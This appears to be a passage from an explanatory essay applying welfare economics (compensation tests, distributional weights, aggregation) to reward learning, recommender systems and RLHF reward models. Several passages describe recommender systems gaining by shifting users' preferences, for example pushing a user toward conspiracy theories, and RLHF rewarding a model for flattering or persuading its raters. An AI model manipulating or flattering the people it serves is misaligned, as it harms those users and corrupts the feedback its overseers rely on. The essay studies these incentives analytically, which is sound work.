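| Bob's initial one | −100 − 100 − 100 = −300 | Never expose him |
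| Bob's at the time of each exposure | −100 + 100 + 100 = +100 | Always expose him |
| Bob's final one | 100 + 100 + 100 = +300 | Always expose him |

The middle row works like a chained sum, because it scores each step with the weights that apply at that step. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning implicitly maximise this total, since they count each click when the user makes it. RLHF is closer to the last row because people judge responses after reading them, which can reward a language model for flattering or persuading those people.

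Including θ in the state would turn the middle row into an ordinary reward function. Training would then have a well-defined goal, but Carroll and colleagues point out that this doesn't settle whether it is the right goal. The same numbers can also fit a story in which the influence seems desirable, such as one where a teacher sets exercises that a student dislikes at first and later values, so we can't determine which changes are legitimate from the numbers alone.

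Shortening the period over which the system plans removes some incentives to influence people but can create others. When the system counts Bob's reactions as they happen, exposing him is worthwhile only over three or more steps. But clickbait gives the highest reward over one step, and its downside appears later, when users stop trusting the recommendations. Carroll and colleagues prove that, in a class of problems with two possible reward functions, a system that plans far enough ahead will always influence the person if doing so permanently raises the average reward that person reports.

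Using the initial reward function removes the direct incentive to make people easier to please. But if Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the designer learns his reward, the best policy under that reward is to keep him one, even if he later starts to change his mind. Retraining the reward may not help, because Bob will again say he wants more conspiracy theories.

A fixed initial reward can even lead the system to change someone's wants. In another example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he will hate it if he becomes one. An assistant that maximises his initial reward function encourages him to become a poet and remain one, even though he gives each step a reward of −10 once he is a poet.

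### Comparisons that survive

A fixed reference reward makes successive comparisons consistent. If the designer scores every policy with the same reward function, whether the initial one, the latest one or some other, a series of improvements can't lead back to the starting policy, and the total gain depends only on the first and last policies. But the chosen reward function can still be wrong, as the examples of Bob and the poet show.

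The designer can avoid choosing by accepting a change only if it doesn't lower the return under any of the reward functions involved and raises it under at least one. A series of such changes can't form a cycle either, because each one raises the sum of the returns under all the reward functions.

The share of changes that pass depends on how differently the reward functions rank policies. With the earlier proxy (3, 1, 0) and true rewards (3, 2, 0), about 88% of the small changes that raise one return also raise the other. But no change of policy passes under all three reward functions in the cycle, (1, 2, 0), (0, 1, 2) and (2, 0, 1). They add up to (3, 3, 3), which gives every policy the same return, so a change that raises the return under one must lower it under another.

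A rise in return under most of the reward functions doesn't guarantee a real improvement. Moving from action one to action two raises the return by 1 under two of the three reward functions and lowers it by 2 under the third. The same is true of the other two steps, which lead back to action one, so the return can rise under most of the reward functions at every step with no overall gain.

Carroll and colleagues apply a similar test to a system as a whole. They call a policy unambiguously desirable if it scores at least as high as doing nothing under every reward function the person could come to have. Such a policy may still influence the person. In Bob's case, only doing nothing passes, because his natural self objects to any exposure. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, including this one, and find that each either allows undesirable influence or is too cautious to be useful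 in some settings.

Different standards are more likely to give the same direction for a change than the same size. In the calculations for American industries, productivity rises greatly by the standards of both 1947 and 2014, but the size of the rise differs.

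## Measures that add up several people

Bob's reward functions conflict because he changes over time. Different people's preferences can also conflict at a single moment, and many measures add them together. National income adds up what everyone in a country buys, and developers often train a chatbot's reward model on the pooled judgements of many people. National income or the reward model's score can rise while some of those people become worse off.

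### Total consumption is nobody's choice

The new-weight test works for one consumer because they could have bought the old bundle instead of the new one. Nobody chooses a country's total consumption this way, because each person chooses only their own purchases, within their own budget.

The shopper described earlier bought 1 apple and 5 pears when apples cost 1 and pears cost 3, then 5 apples and 1 pear when the prices were swapped. One person with fixed tastes wouldn't do this, but the combined purchases of two people can follow this pattern even if each behaves consistently. Suppose Ann wants only apples and Ben wants only pears, and Ann's income rises from 1 to 15 while Ben's falls from 15 to 1. Together they buy what the shopper bought. Ann gains and Ben loses, and the value of their combined purchases rises from 8 to 16 at the new prices but falls from 16 to 8 at the old prices.

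Total purchases can also mislead even when they look like the consistent choices of one person. Economists often model a country as a representative consumer, an imaginary person who would buy exactly what everyone buys in total. *Nonrepresentative Representative Consumers* (Jerison, 1997) shows that this person can prefer one situation when every real consumer prefers another. In one example, a price doubles, and the real consumers need 56% more total income than the representative consumer does to be as well off as before. That example requires an unusual good that people buy more of when its price rises. If people have fixed shares of total income and buy more of every good as they get richer, the discrepancy is small for the price changes economists usually study.

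### The compensation tests

In 1939 Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks tried to judge economic reforms without comparing one person's satisfaction with another's. In *The Foundations of Welfare Economics* (1939), Hicks compared people's preferences to thermometers that work on different principles. He objected that combining the thermometers' readings requires weights, and that equal weights are as arbitrary as any others.

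*Kaldor-Hicks compensation*, in The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics and the Law, explains that a change passes the Kaldor-Hicks test if the winners could compensate the losers and still be better off. The winners don't have to pay. Kaldor's example was the repeal of the English Corn Laws in 1846, which harmed landowners and helped people who bought bread. He considered payment a political question, while Hicks feared that uncompensated losses had discredited sound policies. Hicks recommended considering each reform together with a way to compensate the losers, and counting any output lost because of the compensation.

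Tibor Scitovsky showed in 1941 that a change and its reversal can both pass the compensation test. Suppose Ann now gets a utility of 2 from each apple and 1 from each pear, while Ben gets 1 from each apple and 2 from each pear. The table shows two situations with different total harvests, and one way to redistribute each harvest.

| Situation | Total harvest | Ann has | Ben has | Utilities (Ann, Ben) |
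|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 6 apples, 2 pears | 2 apples | 4 apples, 2 pears | 4, 8 |
| First, redistributed | 6 apples, 2 pears | 5 apples | 1 apple, 2 pears | 10, 5 |
| Second | 2 apples, 6 pears | 2 apples, 4 pears | 2 pears | 8, 4 |
| Second, redistributed | 2 apples, 6 pears | 2 apples, 1 pear | 5 pears | 5, 10 |

Moving from the first situation to the second helps Ann and harms Ben. But Ann could then give Ben 3 pears, making both better off than in the first situation. Moving back helps Ben and harms Ann, but Ben could then give Ann 3 apples, making both better off than in the second situation.

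Adding up gains in money doesn't remove the contradiction. At the second situation's prices of 2 per apple and 1 per pear, Ann could give up 4 and still be as well off as before the change, while Ben would need an extra 2 to be as well off as before. The sum is +2. By symmetry, the sum for moving back is also +2. Robin Boadway showed in 1974 that this can happen even if the total harvest stays the same. The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics and the Law reports that such contradictions usually arise when relative prices change and people switch goods in response.

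Scitovsky's remedy was to approve a change only if it passes the test and its reversal doesn't. Moving from the first row of the table to the last meets this standard, because no division of the first harvest gives Ann at least 5 and Ben at least 10. But the second harvest isn't better for every distribution. The first can give Ann 10 and Ben 5, while the second can give Ann 10 only if Ben gets nothing.

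Samuelson argued in 1950 that a comparison of two harvests should consider every possible way of distributing each one. The best combinations of utilities that a harvest allows form a curve, and one harvest offers better possibilities than another only if its curve lies entirely outside the other's. He concluded that a rise in real national income can't establish that it does.

With the same two harvests, suppose the second leaves Ann with 1 apple, and Ben with 1 apple and 6 pears. Apples cost 1 and pears cost 2 after both harvests, so the old-weight and new-weight tests are the same. The value of total consumption rises from 10 to 14, but Ann's utility falls from 4 to 2 while Ben's rises from 8 to 13. The curves still cross, because the first harvest can give Ann a utility of 10 and Ben a utility of 5, and the second can't.

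When a population's total consumption passes the new-weight test, the old total costs less than the new one at new prices. At those prices, any bundle that leaves a person as well off as they are now costs at least what they now spend, so giving everyone such a bundle would cost at least as much as the new total. No division of the old total could therefore have made everyone as well off as they are now. At least one person must have gained, but others may have lost, and the winners may be unable to compensate them.

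Pigou accepted that a larger potential income means only a potential increase in welfare. But he thought that welfare usually did increase when potential income rose, because technical progress had mostly made mass-produced goods and transport cheaper, and these mattered more to the poor. His argument depends on a historical pattern that might not continue. Graaff (1989), in *Kaldor on Welfare*, treats Kaldor's test as a test of economic efficiency rather than a judgment about who should gain.

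### Gains to people who count differently

To find out whether a change raises social welfare, we need to know how much society values money in each person's hands. Fleurbaey separates this information from the change in the total. Let mᵢ be the small change in the value of person i's consumption at current prices, and let βᵢ be its social value per unit of money. With n people, let β̄ be the average of the βᵢ, and let M be the sum of the mᵢ. The change in welfare is

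β̄M + Σᵢ (βᵢ − β̄)(mᵢ − M/n)

The first term measures the change in the total, and the second shows whether the gains went to people for whom money has a higher social value.

Suppose money has a social value of 3 for one person and 1 for another. The first person loses 1 and the second gains 2. The total rises by 1, and the average social value is 2, so the first term is +2. The average gain is 0.5, so the second term is

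(3 − 2)(−1 − 0.5) + (1 − 2)(2 − 0.5) = −3

Welfare therefore falls by 1, which we can also calculate directly as 3 × (−1) + 1 × 2.

The total is useful only if the distributional term appears beside it. Reporting the total alone would be misleading, even with a warning that it ignores distribution. Fleurbaey points out that we can usually describe a catastrophe as a good event combined with an even worse catastrophe.

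### If society always redistributes

Samuelson (1956) shows in *Social Indifference Curves* that the second term disappears if a government always divides total consumption to maximise a social welfare function. An extra dollar then has the same social value whoever receives it, because otherwise the government would move money to where its value is higher. The highest welfare that a given total can produce therefore acts like one person's utility, and the new-weight test applies to the total.

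Samuelson uses a parable about a family, because it is easier to imagine family members pooling their income and agreeing on how to divide it. A government faces stricter limits. Taxes can discourage work, so it may stop redistributing while money still has a higher social value for some people than for others. Fleurbaey notes that a change that favours the people for whom money has a higher social value can then raise welfare even if the market value of total consumption falls. Jerison adds that a typical rule for dividing income doesn't maximise any social welfare function.

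### If income shares stay fixed

Pigou conjectured that a rise in real national income would always show an improvement if a group's tastes and income shares stayed the same. Moore and Chipman (1980), in *Real National Income with Homothetic Preferences and a Fixed Distribution of Income*, examine this conjecture for people who each buy goods in the same proportions at every income. They show that it is true if and only if everyone has identical preferences, both for an actual improvement, in which everyone gains, and for a potential one, in which the winners could compensate the losers.

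Identical preferences are enough for the new-weight test because everyone then buys the same mixture of goods. Each person's bundle is a fixed share of the total, so if the total passes the test, so does each person's bundle.

Suppose again that Ann wants only apples and Ben wants only pears, and each has half of total income. At prices (1, 1), each spends 4, so the total is (4, 4). At prices (3, 8), each spends 24, so the total is (8, 3). These totals match the purchases of the earlier consumer with utility √(xy), and the change passes the new-weight test. But Ben now has 3 pears instead of 4. Ann can't compensate him, because he already has all the pears and wants nothing else, so the change is neither an actual nor a potential improvement.

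A pass on the new-weight test still supports a weaker conclusion, that the population's community utility function has risen. *Aggregation of Utility Functions* (1958) proves that a population has such a function when incomes are fixed and preferences are of this kind. For Ann and Ben, it is √(xy), where x is Ann's apples and y is Ben's pears, and it rises from 4 to 4.90.

But the function describes what the two people buy, and it may not measure their welfare. Sandomirskiy and Ushchev (2024), in *The geometry of consumer preference aggregation*, point out that different populations can produce the same total demand at all prices. They show that, among these populations, the representative consumer always gives the lowest estimate of the gain. Here, one consumer with utility √(xy) would need an income of 9.80 at the original prices to be as well off as with (8, 3), a gain of 1.80. Ann would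 need 8 and Ben 3, a combined gain of 3. Even this higher estimate conceals Ben's loss, since it adds Ann's gain of 4 to Ben's loss of 1.

*Income Anonymity* (Eden and Mota Freitas, 2023) gives an ethical argument for using the community function when incomes are equal. It assumes that a change is good if it benefits someone and harms nobody, and that swapping two people's incomes doesn't change social welfare when everyone faces the same prices. If people have different preferences, at most one social ranking satisfies both principles. When each person buys goods in the same proportions at every income, that ranking is by the sum of the logarithms of people's utilities, which for Ann and Ben gives the same order as √(xy).

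The second principle is controversial. A disabled person may have to spend part of their income on mobility that others have for free, so equal incomes may not be fair. If incomes are unequal, the community function also weights people's logarithms by their shares of income, so someone with 90% of the income counts nine times as much as someone with 10%. The existing distribution is optimal under these weights only because we chose them to match it.

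### Sen's weights on each person's goods

Sen dropped the assumption that the distribution is optimal. He treated a loaf for Ann and a loaf for Ben as different goods, each with its own weight in social welfare. If everyone faces the same market prices, this reduces to one weight αᵢ per person, and the measure becomes

α₁(p · q₁) + α₂(p · q₂) + … + αₙ(p · qₙ)

where qᵢ is person i's bundle. If the social welfare function is concave, or at least never ranks a mixture of two distributions below both of them, the argument from supporting prices applies. A rise in this sum is sufficient for higher welfare, provided that both the prices and the weights are those of the new situation.

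The change that reduced Ann's utility from 4 to 2 raised the value of total consumption from 10 to 14. The value of Ann's bundle fell by 1 and the value of Ben's rose by 5, so the weighted sum rises unless Ann's weight is at least five times Ben's. Someone who gives her six times his weight would not approve of the change.

The theory includes no rule for choosing these weights. One option is to base them on rank, with the highest weight for the person who spends least. In a large population, the measure then equals total consumption multiplied by one minus the Gini coefficient, a common measure of inequality that runs from 0 to 1. Fleurbaey cites a proof by Hammond that, unless everyone divides each extra unit of income between goods in the same way, such weights fit no welfare function that respects everyone's preferences. Fleurbaey also notes that when two countries are compared, each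 can come out better off than the other under its own weights.

### When a transfer to the poor backfires

The new-weight test can also take account of distribution without exact weights for each person. Foster, Majumdar and Mitra (1990), in *Inequality and Welfare in Market Economies*, value everyone's old and new bundles at the new prices and rank people by the results. They then compare the old and new totals for the poorest person, the poorest two, and so on up to the whole population. If no total falls and at least one rises, welfare is higher under every welfare function that treats people alike, rises with each person's utility and doesn't favour inequality. Their proof assumes that everyone has the same utility function, with diminishing returns.

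For instance, suppose two people's new bundles cost 5 and 10, and their old ones would have cost 4 and 10.5. The poorer person's figure rises from 4 to 5 and the total for both from 14.5 to 15, so the change passes the test even though the richer person's new bundle is worth less than the old one.

Both situations should be valued at the same prices. Foster and colleagues give an example in which a gift to poorer people makes incomes more equal but lowers welfare. Two poor people each start with 8 units of the first good and 4 of the second, while a rich person has 80 and 40. They all have the same utility function and can trade. The poor people spend everything on the first good, while the rich person would split each extra unit of income equally between the two goods.

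The rich person then gives one poor person 0.1 units of the first good and 0.05 of the second, and gives the other 7.9 units of the first and 3.95 of the second.

| | Before the gift | After the gift |
|---|---|---|
| Price of first good relative to second | 1 | 7/6 |
| First poor person's consumption | (12, 0) | (11.57, 0) |
| Second poor person's consumption | (12, 0) | (22.71, 0) |
| Rich person's consumption | (72, 48) | (61.71, 48) |
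| Utilities | 600, 600, 610 | 593, 601, 609 |

The gift moves income to people who spend it all on the first good, so that good becomes more expensive. The first poor person receives very little and buys only that good, so they lose more from the price rise than they gain from the gift. Their share of total income still rises, from 8.3% to 8.4%. Total utility falls from about 1,810 to 1,803, because utility drops steeply when consumption of the first good falls below 12. Taking the gift back would therefore raise both inequality and welfare.

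### One policy for many people

In an economy, each person has their own bundle, but everyone affected by a policy shares the same occupancy measure. Let Rᵢ be person i's reward function and wᵢ their weight. The weighted sum of their returns is

Σᵢ wᵢ(Rᵢ · x) = (Σᵢ wᵢRᵢ) · x

For a utilitarian who accepts these weights, a change of any size is therefore an improvement if and only if it raises the return of the combined reward function.

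The weights are hard to choose because multiplying one person's rewards by 10 doesn't change how that person ranks policies, but it gives that person ten times the weight in the combined reward. Hicks's objection to combining thermometers applies here too. If the weights are wrong, the combined reward is a proxy, and it forms a hackable pair with the correctly weighted reward unless the two are equivalent. For example, if the correct weights are 3 for one user and 1 for another, a change that lowers the first user's return by 1 and raises the second's by 2 increases the unweighted average but reduces welfare.

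Many ideas of fairness don't correspond to fixed weights. Suppose two users have rewards of (4, 0, 1) and (0, 3, 1) for three actions in a single state. The table shows the best policy under three objectives, with occupancies scaled to sum to 1.

| Objective | Best policy | First user's return | Second user's return | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average return | (1, 0, 0) | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Sum of logarithms | (1/2, 1/2, 0) | 2 | 1.5 | 1.75 |
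| Lower of the two returns | (3/7, 4/7, 0) | 1.71 | 1.71 | 1.71 |

The average is linear, so some deterministic policy always maximises it. The other two objectives are concave in the returns and therefore in the occupancies, so the gradient tests for concave objectives apply. For the sum of logarithms, the gradient weights each user by one over their current return, so users with lower returns count for more. These weights correspond to Sen's. As with his, a designer must calculate them at the new policy to prove an improvement.

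Compensation is harder here than in a market. The first user gains a lot when the policy always takes action one, but has no goods to give the second user. Unless the first user can give the second money or something else outside the policy, the only way to help the second user is to change the policy.

### What pooled comparisons measure

Designers rarely know each person's reward function. They usually collect comparisons from many judges and fit one score to each response, often without recording who made which comparison. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) call anything that affects a judgement but is missing from the data "hidden context". They prove that when hidden context differs between judges, the usual method ranks responses by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often people prefer it to the alternatives.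 This ranking doesn't generally match the ranking by average utility.

If judges compare every pair of responses equally often, the Bradley–Terry scores that best fit the data rank the responses by total wins. This is because the fitted model predicts each response's actual number of wins, and it predicts more wins for responses with higher scores.

A win shows which response a judge prefers, but not always how strongly. Suppose 60% of judges value response A at 3 more than response B, and 40% value B at 10 more than A. B is then better by 2.2 on average. But if the judges never make mistakes, A wins 60% of comparisons and gets the higher score. If their errors follow the Bradley–Terry model, A still wins 57%.

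Random errors give more information about strength of preference when the differences are small. If both differences in the example were a tenth as large, A would win only 45% of comparisons, and B would correctly get the higher score. When a response's advantage is small, the chance of preferring it rises almost in proportion to that advantage, so the Borda count approximately follows average utility. The chance levels off near 1 as the advantage grows.

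The ranking can also depend on which other responses are in the data. Suppose 60% of judges rank three responses A, B, C from best to worst, and 40% rank them B, C, A. A majority prefers A to B. But if we add up each response's share of wins against the other two, A gets 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2 and B gets 0.4 + 1 = 1.4. Including C therefore puts B ahead of A, even though no judge's preference between A and B has changed.

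Siththaranjan and colleagues propose estimating a range of possible scores for each response instead of just one. A wide range can reveal that judges disagree or apply different standards. They tested this on data in which some judgements concerned helpfulness and others harmlessness. Penalising responses with uncertain scores made the language model less vulnerable to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around its safety training.

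Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, ask how much average utility can be lost by learning from pooled comparisons. They assume that each judge follows their own Bradley–Terry model, with a parameter β that is higher when judges choose their preferred response more reliably. In the worst case, the ratio of the best possible average utility to what standard RLHF achieves is at least about β. With a penalty for departing from a reference model, the ratio can grow exponentially with β or without limit, depending on which pairs the judges compare. Nash learning from human feedback, which is designed to find a policy that no other policy beats in more than half of comparisons, limits the ratio to about β/2. No method that uses only such comparisons can guarantee a lower ratio.
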